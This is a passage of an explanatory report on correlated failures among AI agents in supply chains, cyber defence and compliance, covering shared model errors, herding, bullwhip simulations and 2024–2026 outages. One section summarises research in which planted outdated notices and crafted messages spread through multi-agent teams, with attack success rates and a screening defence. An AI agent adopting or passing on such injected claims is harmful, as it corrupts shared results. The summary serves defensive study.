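That share depends heavily on the form of the question. When Chen asked 52 models 130 multiple-choice science questions, every question received a correct answer from at least one model, perhaps through guessing. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on the same 10. An agent that writes a purchase order or a legal summary also has no options to choose from. A sanctions check that ends in "clear" or "block" is closer to multiple choice, so unanimous errors may be rarer there.

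These counts are small, so the 17 mathematics failures are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a unanimous failure. Five language models marked the written science answers, so the marking could contain shared errors too.

### Errors passed from agent to agent

Models can make the same mistake without any contact, but agents that work together can also pass mistakes on to each other. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, an influential catalogue of how such teams fail, lists 14 kinds of failure. According to a summary in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), it draws on 150 expert-annotated transcripts, in which the dominant problems were misalignment between agents and missing checks. A later catalogue, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), notes that one failure can have several interacting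 causes. It is therefore hard to tell from a transcript alone whether a different arrangement of agents would have prevented the failure.

To measure the effect of team structure, researchers have to change it and hold everything else constant. Yubin Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams of up to four had the same tools and total computing budget. The table shows the average share of tasks completed in four of the six task sets.

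| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Office tasks | Software repair | Step-by-step planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35% | 63% | 52% | 57% |
| Separate agents, answers joined together | 55% | 56% | 44% | 17% |
| Agents under a coordinator | 63% | 62% | 51% | 28% |
| Agents that debate as equals | 61% | 66% | 49% | 33% |
| Coordinator plus debate | 60% | 62% | 51% | 35% |

Financial analysis splits easily into parts that agents can research in parallel, but the planning task, crafting objects in the video game Minecraft, does not, and teams used much of their budget on messages. Across all six sets, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Teams with a coordinator did better than separate agents in five sets, but the separate agents were easy to beat because nothing compared their answers before the software joined them.

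The paper reports that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and that a coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times. Both figures are estimates, taken from the transcripts, of the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong results. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Separate agents, the worst arrangement overall, failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for one agent. The amplification figure did not help to predict performance once Yubin Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

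In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) traced how a single error spreads through a team of agents, which average success rates do not show. They built teams with six popular orchestration frameworks and included in the first agent's instructions a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up repeating the notice or relying on it, even in teams where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

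The team's structure affected how fast the error spread. In a chain, it passed from one agent to the next. Under a coordinator, it reached all the workers as soon as the coordinator accepted it. When every agent saw every message, it reached the whole team within three steps.

Where an error started mattered even more. In two frameworks with a coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached 100% of the team, while the same error planted in a worker reached 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. A coordinator can therefore stop a worker's mistake from spreading, but its own mistakes reach the whole team. If wholesaler A put one agent in charge of forecasting, buying and sanctions checks, that agent would deserve most of the testing.

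These results fit some models of cascades better than others. In Watts's networks, a member with ten neighbours barely reacts when one fails. Xie and colleagues instead fitted their data with a formula in which each misinformed colleague gives an agent another chance to adopt the falsehood. In open discussion, the chance was 37% per colleague per round, so an agent with four misinformed colleagues would adopt it in a single round with a probability of 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. Agents recovered at a rate of at most 2.5% per round. In this formula extra links only increase the danger, but real teams also need links to pass on useful information. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* cites earlier experiments in which moderately sparse communication worked best for that reason.

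The experiment measures what happens once a bad instruction is in place. Agents are normally supposed to follow their instructions, so near-total spread from that starting point is less surprising. When Xie's team sent a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it usually corrupted the final result in fewer than one run in eight. Deliberately crafted attacks succeeded much more often, at rates from 32% to 100% depending on the framework and task.

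The team also built a defence that screens messages between the agents. It breaks each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed and, in its stricter settings, checks doubtful ones against outside evidence. The defence kept the falsehood out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. This suggests that a record of where claims came from may protect a group of agents better than another agent that reads the same messages. The tests did not include attackers who adapted to the defence.

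Testing every possible team would be slow, so *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) predicts how far errors will spread from the way individual agents respond to them. Across ten subject areas, the predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the measured one. The predicted amounts were less dependable, with an average error between 0.02 and 0.49 depending on the subject. An engineer could use such a ranking to decide which agent to fix first, but a supervisor estimating the size of a cascade would need more accurate predictions, because when each failure causes almost one more, a small prediction error greatly changes the estimate.

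### Herding

Agents might also fail together by copying each other. To test this, Hansen and Lee (2025) used AI agents in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* to repeat an experiment that other economists had run in 2009 with 32 financial professionals. Traders deal in an asset that starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each informed trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader herds by ignoring the signal and following the majority.

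Hansen and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, replaced the professionals with four language models and averaged the models' decisions. In the first version of the game, ignoring the signal is never profitable. The professionals followed their signals fully in 46% of decisions and the models in 61%. In the second version, the price reacts too slowly to earlier trades, so following the crowd can be profitable. The professionals followed their signals in 51% of these decisions and the models in 97%. The professionals herded in about 5% of decisions in the first version and 6% in the second, while the models did not herd in either.

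This is evidence against the fear that AI agents will naturally herd, but the agents avoided herding partly through poor reasoning. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 30 if its signal was unfavourable, so it would sell in that case. It had left out the earlier trades, which made the asset worth 83 even with an unfavourable signal, so buying was the profitable choice.

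Hansen and Lee then gave the agents guidance on how to maximise profit. With this guidance, the agents herded in 47% of decisions in the second version and fully followed their own signals in only 19%. Hansen and Lee treat the guidance as a stand-in for the tuning that a financial firm would probably do before letting an agent trade. The reassuring result therefore applies best to untuned models, which firms are less likely to use. Profitable herding can bring information into prices faster, but it can also cause sharp price movements that later reverse.

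A small change in wording also had a large effect. The agents followed their signals in 99% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad news. This fell to 51% when the experimenters swapped the colours, and in a quarter of decisions the agents would have sold on good news and bought on bad. If many firms fed their agents data from one supplier, an odd label in that data could cause a correlated failure even if no agent copied another.

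The design also excludes the situation that worries regulators most. Each agent in the experiment received its own private signal, but the agents at many real firms may read the same news report. If they all follow that report with 97% consistency, they will make the same trade without herding. Hansen and Lee explicitly set aside the effects of many firms using the same model, which Ross and colleagues did address in their simulated markets.

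Larger simulations give mixed results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes one market with up to 1,000 simulated investors in which optimistic beliefs spread and produced self-fulfilling bubbles. In another simulated market, agents with similar prompts behaved alike. In a separate test, models copied analysts' ratings when the ratings appeared in their input. According to the survey, nobody has tested which behaviour would dominate in live markets.

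The type of AI also matters. In an experiment described by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), agents that learned by trial and error tended strongly to exit early, which made the simulated system unstable. Language models coped with the same economic conditions. A supervisor who knows only that a firm uses "AI" for such decisions would not know which behaviour to expect.

Supply chains have no close equivalent of these stock-market experiments yet, but the tools to run one exist. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes Microsoft's open-source simulated market, in which customers' agents find businesses, negotiate with the businesses' agents and complete purchases. It is meant partly to measure how well such a market serves its users and how vulnerable it is to manipulation and bias. Researchers could use a simulation like this to test whether buying agents built on different models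 turn to the same manufacturer when another closes.

According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, no experiment has yet tested whether agents act more alike during a crisis. The paper's warning about extreme losses depends on the assumption that they do. The test would be simple in principle, since researchers could run the same agents through calm and turbulent periods and compare how closely their decisions match.

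### Independence from several models

In most of these tests, taking a vote among several models, as a firm worried about shared mistakes might do, was no better than using the best model alone. In the Colombian study, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote did not always select that answer. In Guneet Kohli's test, nine models together scored 72.0%, and the best one alone scored 71.8%.

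A group of models can do worse than its best member, partly because weak models can outvote a strong one. Chen tried all 455 ways of choosing three models from a group of 15. On the harder questions, the vote scored an average of 10 percentage points lower than the best of the three. But among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points. On mathematics problems, where the models' errors overlapped more, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

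Selecting models for their differences has not helped much either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares 200 especially varied groups of models with other groups of equal ability. Models in the varied groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference was again small enough to be due to chance.

A firm could have a person review cases where its models disagree, instead of following the majority vote. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 91% of those answers were right. A wholesaler that automated only unanimous decisions would make far fewer mistakes than one that followed the majority. But on material this difficult, a clerk would have to handle the other 68% of cases, and 9% of the automated decisions would still be wrong.

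Using several models therefore gave some independence, though much less than you would expect from the number of developers. All these tests concern wrong answers, and none took a model offline. A second model can be a good fallback during an outage even if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Wholesaler A may have sound reasons to keep a second model ready, as long as it does not also rely on that model to catch the first one's errors.

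It is unclear whether agents across a whole country would be more or less alike than those in the laboratory. Real firms give their agents different data, rules and tools, which should make the agents' errors more varied than answers to an identical exam question. But firms that rent the same procurement application may also share its prompts and default settings. The experiments hold each model fixed, whereas a developer can change a model for thousands of customers overnight. They also leave out the clerks, customers and suppliers who might notice a strange order and question it.

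Small samples are especially weak evidence about rare events. Chen found no unanimous failures among 130 multiple-choice questions, but the true rate could still be almost 3%. The shared cloud in the 100-firm example mattered even with a failure rate of just 0.2%. To rule out unanimous errors at that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 1,500 cases with no unanimous errors. A sanctions authority could run such a test by sending the same few thousand realistic orders to the agents of several wholesalers and counting the orders that every agent got wrong.

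## Trials in supply chains, cyber defence and compliance

Tests with exam questions and invented markets show how alike agents are, but not how that similarity could affect a hospital's supplies. Researchers have also tested agents on tasks closer to the work of wholesalers, security teams and banks, nearly always in simulations or on recorded data.

### Supply chains

Companies already use language models to analyse contracts, screen suppliers and forecast demand. In 2026, vendors announced the first commercial agents that choose freight carriers, according to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). In simulations, researchers have let agents place every order in a chain of companies.

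A chain like this can suffer from the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in demand grow into large swings in orders upstream, towards the factory. Suppose hospitals order 100 boxes of infusion sets a week from wholesaler A. The manufacturer, the tubing maker and A each try to hold two weeks' worth of stock. One week the hospitals order 110 boxes. A assumes demand will stay at 110, so it orders 110 boxes to replace what it sold and 20 more to raise its stock. The manufacturer sees A's order jump from 100 to 130 and applies the same rule, as does the tubing maker.

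| Week | Hospitals order | Wholesaler A orders | Manufacturer orders | Tubing maker orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |

A 10% rise in demand almost quadruples the tubing maker's order for plastic, and a week later the order drops to nothing, even though nobody in the chain has made an obvious mistake.

Researchers usually study the effect with the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next company up the chain. Deliveries take weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and both spare stock and shortages cost money. Players tend to forget what they have already ordered and order it again.

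Agents can beat people at this game. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with more than 100 students from 12 university classes. Agents running on Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model, had 77% lower costs than the students, and up to 80% lower with a spending limit and better data. Without the limit or the better data, GPT-5 mini had 33% lower costs than the students. Some earlier models had roughly double the students' costs.

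Results varied widely between runs. Over 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst game. With Qwen-3 4B, orders varied more between games for companies further upstream and in later weeks. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer did not reduce it, which suggests that the model lacked a sound ordering policy. A spending limit worked better, halving the variation in cost and cutting the cost of the worst game by 45%.

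Training helped most, but only when it covered the whole chain. Training one shared model on the costs of all four companies cut average costs from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of the worst game from 2,847 to 1,353. When each company's agent learned only from its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Sharing a model made this chain more reliable, but real companies would have to pool their cost data to copy the result, and they would then share any flaws in the trained model.

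Results differ on how strongly agents amplify changes in demand. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the variance of orders grew by 74% to 82% in chains of DeepSeek or GPT agents, though the agents were steadier than human teams. Sharing data on stock levels reduced the swings in these chains, but Long and colleagues found that such data often made swings worse. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), a pilot with three small models, the variance of the top supplier's orders was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand.

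Amar also showed that a few games can't establish much. When one model replayed the same game with the same customer demand, the amplification figure for the top supplier changed from 8 to 134. The pilot used only three patterns of demand, so a rerun could reverse its conclusions about how a model handles a disruption.

An accident in the same pilot shows how an outage could spread. Some requests to the models failed, partly because one model hit a usage limit. The software recorded each failure as an order of zero, so the supplier could not tell a broken agent from a customer that needed no stock. If a model used by many wholesalers went offline, manufacturers might mistake the missing orders for a fall in demand and cut production just before the wholesalers returned with a backlog. As a simple safeguard, the ordering software could report that it had no decision or repeat the usual order.

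### When companies share a forecast or a favourite supplier

Companies can also disrupt each other by responding to the same true information. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) simulated a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory. All four received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the importer's port for three days. Four days later, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%.

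The experimenters first tested a simple formula for ordering enough each day to restore a fixed level of stock. When only the importer added extra stock equal to the expected shortage, the warning made almost no difference to the chain's average cost. When all four companies followed the same rule, the warning raised the cost by 63 units, more than the 58 the typhoon itself would have cost on average. The retailer and wholesaler had drawn stock away from the importer, which needed it most.

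Language-model agents then ran all four companies, with the same model at each. The table compares the four models with the formula, which kept extra stock only at the importer, across ten simulated demand patterns. The extra orders are those placed when the update raised the risk.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered after the warning | Average change in cost due to the warning |
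|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 593 | 14 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 13 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 26 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 47 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33 | +169 |

Three of the four models over-ordered, and even their retailers and wholesalers stocked up. The two GPT models' cost increases could be due to chance, but both Claude models did worse in all ten patterns. When the storm did close the port, the warning tripled the backlog at Sonnet's importer. Sonnet's agents, like people, made the mistake of taking little account of goods already on their way.

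In normal weather, none of these models produced a bullwhip effect, and all had lower costs than a formula that imitates human players. A company that tested its agents only in normal weather would have missed the problem. Joo and colleagues never mixed models within a chain, so their results cannot separate the effect of agents using the same model from the effect of their receiving the same warning.

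Ezaki and colleagues used a mix of AI models in a simulated freight market, a setting similar to several wholesalers choosing a manufacturer. Fifty agents each had one load to ship per day and ranked their three preferred carriers out of 20. When agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google faced the same 20 carriers, all three groups had the same favourite on the first day. That carrier received between 19 and 38 of the 50 first choices, far more than it could carry.

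The crowding eased without intervention because the agents tried other carriers once the favourite filled up and raised its price. The three most popular carriers' share of first choices fell from 79% on the first day to 42% by the end of the month, but the average price rose by about 80%. About 90% of loads still found a carrier. When the experimenters replaced the agents with a single fixed scoring rule, all 50 shippers kept ranking the carriers in the same way, and only 23% of loads found a carrier. The variation between the agents' choices therefore provided some protection, even though they all used the same model.

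Splitting the shippers among the three developers' models had no clear effect, but showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced the top three carriers' share from 46% to 29% and doubled the shippers' average gain. In the simulated stock market, changes to trading rules also helped more than adding model providers.

Manufacturers of infusion sets could also publish their spare capacity, but the freight market had 30% more capacity than it needed, and in a real shortage such news might encourage hoarding. *ShortageSim* (2025) simulates a drug market in which AI buyers and manufacturers respond to notices from the American medicines regulator. Joo and colleagues report that early alerts more than doubled stockpiling in the simulation while total supply barely changed. A regulator might do better to limit each buyer's orders before warning all buyers at once.

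### Cyber defence

Security teams at large organisations sort through alerts from monitoring software, which can number tens of thousands a day and are nearly all harmless. An agent can take over the first stage of this work. It searches the organisation's records, then either closes the alert or passes it to an analyst. If it closes an alert about a real attack, analysts may never see it.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity, 225 of them caused by an attack. It compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The best missed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70%. One agent that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 errors but changed 79 correct decisions into errors.

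All five methods missed the same 26 attack alerts, compared with about nine expected if their errors had been independent. The agents often closed an alert because their searches returned nothing. One method dismissed 99% of attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 30% when it found some. If a company that stores security records for hundreds of customers lost a few hours of data, the customers' agents might all take the gap to mean that nothing had happened.

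A different arrangement of the same model reduced the share of attacks missed to 3%. One agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The third agent also needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. Analysts had to examine 18% of all alerts, compared with 9% to 14% with the other methods.

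Agents in this trial often failed because they stopped searching too soon. A second agent can notice missing evidence even if it has no better judgement, so the gain is consistent with the finding that a second agent shares many of the first one's mistakes. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because Tsegai and colleagues designed the arrangement after studying failures on the same alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of website scanning, and only two came from an attacker gaining greater control of a machine.

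Agents also find and repair flaws in software. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours in August 2025. They searched 53 versions of widely used programs for flaws and wrote patches, which are code changes that remove them. According to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the winning team combined several independent methods of finding flaws with eight patching agents that used different strategies. The scoring encouraged experiments, since a system lost only 6% of its points if half its submissions were wrong, but a hospital could not tolerate that rate of error in the patches it installs.

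Work on live software shows larger gains in speed. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to search their own code. The organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. They found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

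Repairs were much slower. By late May 2026, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, so the figure understates how many flaws maintainers would eventually fix. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objects that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its data and disputes that the model finds flaws better than its rivals do. Anthropic says it must keep flaws secret until users have installed the patches. That is a normal precaution, but it leaves outsiders dependent on Anthropic's own figures.

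Evidence that agents speed up alert sorting is much weaker. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an agent reduced the average time per alert from 7.5 to 6 minutes, but the test used six invented alerts and simulated times.

Automated defence could concentrate risk through shared blind spots, and also through a faulty action that a security supplier applies to all its customers. For example, an agent might write a patch that removes a flaw but stops hospitals' ordering software from starting. If the supplier installed it everywhere within minutes, all the hospitals would lose that software at once. A faulty CrowdStrike update caused this kind of failure in 2024, without an AI agent. Anthropic advises organisations to test and install patches faster, which gives attackers less time but leaves less time to catch a bad patch. Installing a patch at a few organisations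 first would limit the damage.

Agents could also disconnect healthy services. Suppose a list of dangerous internet addresses wrongly includes wholesaler A's ordering portal, and security agents at 50 hospitals block it. The hospitals can no longer order from A, even though its systems are working. Even in the most accurate arrangement that Tsegai and colleagues tested, about one in 20 of the alerts passed to analysts was harmless. An analyst loses a few minutes on such an alert, but an agent with the power to disconnect machines could interrupt a service each time. None of these trials gave agents that power over a live network, so they do not show how often this would happen.

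Organisations that refuse to automate also take a risk. Attackers can use the same kinds of models to find flaws, and a team that checks alerts by hand may never reach the important one. The case for automation is strongest in tasks such as searching for flaws, where a mistake wastes time but does not interrupt a service. Automatic blocking needs stronger evidence, especially when one supplier controls it for many organisations.

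### Compliance

Besides checking sanctions lists, banks must look for money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their money came from. As part of this work, banks search for news that links a customer to crime, which is called adverse media screening. In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built an agent that searches the web, reads what it finds and gives each person a risk score. They tested several models on politicians and other public figures, people on sanctions lists and regulators' watchlists, and names with no known problems taken from academic sources.

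The agent could distinguish high-risk from low-risk people, but academics may be unusually easy to clear because there is plenty of harmless information about them online. A small manufacturer whose owner has the same name as a convicted smuggler would be a harder test. Agents at different banks would probably find the same few articles about that owner, so they might make the same mistake even if they used different models.

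*AMLBench* (2026) tests agents on the later task of tracing stolen or laundered money through cryptocurrency transactions. The agent receives a few clues, chooses which transactions to look up and decides when to stop. Agents could therefore show the same weakness as in cyber defence, where they closed cases after fruitless searches. Every model gets the same cases and tools, so researchers could use the benchmark to check whether different models lose the trail at the same point.

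Neither trial measures how often several banks would make the same mistake, and neither covers reports to regulators. The Colombian law test is stronger evidence of shared errors, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, but it used exam questions. To see why shared errors matter, suppose each bank misses 10% of a hard-to-detect kind of illegal payment or customer and wrongly refuses 5% of a certain kind of honest company.

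| Event | If banks' errors are independent | If banks' errors are identical |
|---|---|---|
| An illegal payment passes checks at three banks | 0.1% | 10% |
| At least one of five banks accepts a money launderer | 41% | 10% |
| All five banks wrongly refuse an honest company | 0.00003% | 5% |

Identical errors make a series of checks far weaker. They also make it harder for a launderer to find one careless bank, though a launderer who deceives one can then open accounts at all five. Honest companies have the most to lose, because if one bank wrongly rejects them, the others will too. If the infusion-set manufacturer is wrongly rejected, wholesalers may be unable to pay it, and hospitals could run short of infusion sets even though its factory is working normally. Real banks would fall somewhere between the two columns.

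These errors can stay hidden for months. A money launderer who is wrongly accepted will not complain, and the bank may learn of the mistake only from a later police investigation. A company that is wrongly refused may not learn why, and if four more banks also refuse it, it looks guilty. Supervisors often look for banks whose results differ from those of their peers, but a shared error moves all the results in the same direction. A shared mistake in regulatory reports would be hard to spot for the same reason. Supervisors could find such errors sooner by giving every bank the same test cases with known answers, or by having people recheck a random sample of both approvals and refusals.

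### How the three functions differ

No trial compares the three functions directly, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on how each one works.

| Function | Speed of a shared failure | Visibility | Ease of fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chains | Days to weeks, depending on stock | Shortages are obvious, but their cause may lie several companies away | Fairly easy for routine orders, harder when choosing a new supplier |
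| Cyber defence | Minutes for a faulty action, possibly months for a missed attack | A blocked service is obvious, but a missed attack is not | Hard, because people cannot check every alert |
| Compliance | Immediate for a blocked payment, months for a missed case | Low, because agreement between banks looks like confirmation | Possible by hand, but slow when many cases arrive together |

Restocking has the simplest fallback. In the typhoon trial, the basic formula cost less than each of the four models, even in normal weather. It used the exact pattern of demand, an advantage real companies do not have. Still, wholesaler A could keep such a formula ready at little cost and rely on its stock while staff switched over.

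Cyber defence leaves much less time to switch, so organisations need to decide in advance what happens if the agent fails. Simple rules could keep blocking known threats while analysts examine only the alerts about the most important machines. The analysts would also need a way to reconnect a service without the agent's approval. In compliance, a bank can often delay opening an account until a person has checked the customer, but it may not be able to delay payments for medical supplies. It could keep a list of essential suppliers that its staff have already checked and review their payments first.

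Supply chains, cyber defence and compliance depend on each other. If a wholesaler's buying agent fails, a clerk can calculate the next order with a formula, but the manufacturer must still pass a sanctions check, and the order must go through a portal that security agents can block. A wholesaler that uses one model for all of these tasks could switch it off in a planned exercise and measure how long its staff take to place, clear and pay for one order.

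## Outages, compromised software, agent errors and lost access

Companies can plan an exercise in which they switch off a model, but real failures come without warning and often outside working hours. Several failures have already affected the software, cloud services and models that agents depend on, and in a few cases the agents themselves caused the damage.

### Faulty updates and cloud failures

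The best-known failure of shared software is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers' Windows computers on 19 July 2024. The computers crashed, many of them again at every restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. But these machines belonged mostly to big organisations, so airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures.

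CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to repair them one at a time, which took days. A developer can restore the previous version of a hosted model for every customer at once, so a bad model update should be quicker to reverse. But people would still have to undo each order and payment that agents had already made.

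The cloud failure of October 2025 began with a much smaller fault in the automated programs that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to maintain the internet addresses of its database service, DynamoDB. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one copy of a program in northern Virginia, running unusually late, replaced the current list of addresses with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, which left the address record empty. Other systems could no longer find the database, and the automation could not repair the record.

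Engineers restored the addresses by hand in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted another 12 hours because other systems had failed in the meantime:

1. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When the database returned, it tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts expired before it could finish, and each failed attempt added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited new work and restarted parts of the system.
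2. Customers could then start new servers, but a backlog delayed the servers' network settings.
3. An automatic health check mistook the delay for a fault and repeatedly removed healthy equipment from service, until engineers turned off part of the automation.

This was a true cascade, caused without AI by automated programs that acted on outdated or misleading information. A security agent that disconnected a wholesaler's healthy ordering portal would make much the same mistake as the health check.

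The outage-tracking service DownDetector received more than 17 million reports about 3,500 organisations (Goodin, 2025, *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*). The messaging service Signal was down for hours (heise online, 2025, *AWS Outage*). The fault also affected customers who kept nothing in Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some users of an AWS data-analysis service could not run queries in any region, because the software checked their user groups through a system in Virginia.

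Some fallbacks worked. Customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still use them, though updates to and from Virginia were delayed. Servers that were already running stayed up. AWS's customer support site also switched to another region as planned, but a separate component then supplied invalid account data, which locked legitimate customers out for almost three hours. The site's designers had prepared for that component to stop responding, but not for it to return invalid data.

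AWS has since decided to limit how much equipment a health check can remove at once. Kohli's simulated stock market similarly caps agents' trading. Both limits give people time to notice a bad automated decision, but they do not improve the decisions themselves.

### Outages at AI developers

OpenAI's status reports describe at least five outages between March and July 2026. They affected ChatGPT, the programming agent Codex and the API, which other companies' software uses to reach a model.

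| Date | Duration | Trigger | Services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 30 minutes | A scheduling system ran many queued actions at once | Mainly the API, some Codex |
| 2 June | 2 hours 15 minutes | A fault that spread through shared internal infrastructure | API, ChatGPT and Codex |
| 14 July | 40 minutes | A configuration change sent traffic to too few machines | ChatGPT website |
| 23 July | More than 1 hour 45 minutes | Network problems involving an outside provider | API, ChatGPT and Codex |
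| 25 July | Two periods, the second lasting 34 minutes | An incompatible configuration update | API, ChatGPT and Codex |

Most of these faults began with OpenAI's own changes or automation. OpenAI (2026) said that in the March outage, the queued actions temporarily reduced the capacity available to its models. In July, OpenAI ended the 40-minute outage by reversing the routing change.

Three of the five outages hit all three services, which share internal systems. OpenAI reported that the 25 July update disrupted a service that supports logins. If a wholesaler ran its buying agent on the API and planned for staff to use ChatGPT as a backup, that morning's fault could have disrupted both.

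An outage can also trigger the wrong response in software that calls the model. On 2 June, according to OpenAI, Codex wrongly rejected requests with an error code that normally means a user has sent too many. A program that received the code might have waited and tried again when it should have switched to another supplier.

OpenAI's outage of 23 July came partly from outside the company. BTW Media counted 18 affected components and reported that OpenAI had not named the infrastructure provider helping it with a fix. Customers therefore could not tell from early reports whether their second AI supplier relied on the same provider. In its later write-up, OpenAI promised better planning for shared network links and faster, more targeted defence by the provider against attacks that flood a network with traffic.

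The Next Web (2026) argued that such outages matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may stop in the middle of a task. For example, a buying agent could lose access to its model after ordering 40,000 infusion sets but before recording the order. When access returned, the agent might order another 40,000. The wholesaler could prevent this by giving each order a unique number and having the manufacturer reject duplicates.

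### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

| Service | Problem began | Resolved | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6.23 a.m. | 9.16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
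| Grok (SpaceXAI) | About 6.30 a.m. | 10.05 a.m. | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7.43 a.m. | 9.15 a.m. | A routing error, with a fix at 8.17 a.m. |

Claude and Grok may have failed because of a shared fault at a Memphis data centre, but this is unconfirmed. SpaceXAI owns the chips there, and Anthropic agreed in May to use all the centre's computing capacity (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*, 2026). SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them (Bell, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). Anthropic also rents capacity from other companies and attributed its outage only to infrastructure.

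The failure at OpenAI is harder to explain. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that morning, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally. Some users suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since OpenAI's problem began 80 minutes after Anthropic's, but OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention a surge in traffic. If the users were right, customers switching to a fallback service spread the failure from one developer to another.

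Simultaneous outages could also be a coincidence. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that outages are common at these services but that all three rarely fail at once. If each developer had 50 two-hour incidents a year at random times, all three would overlap about once in 51 years. With 100 three-hour incidents each, they would overlap about once in three years. Coincidental overlaps would be more likely if incidents cluster in American working hours.

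Cursor, an AI programming agent, also went down. Its maker blamed the outages at both Claude and Grok, according to 9to5Google, so having two model suppliers did not protect it. If the Memphis explanation is right, Cursor was like the firms in the earlier calculation whose two suppliers ran on one cloud.

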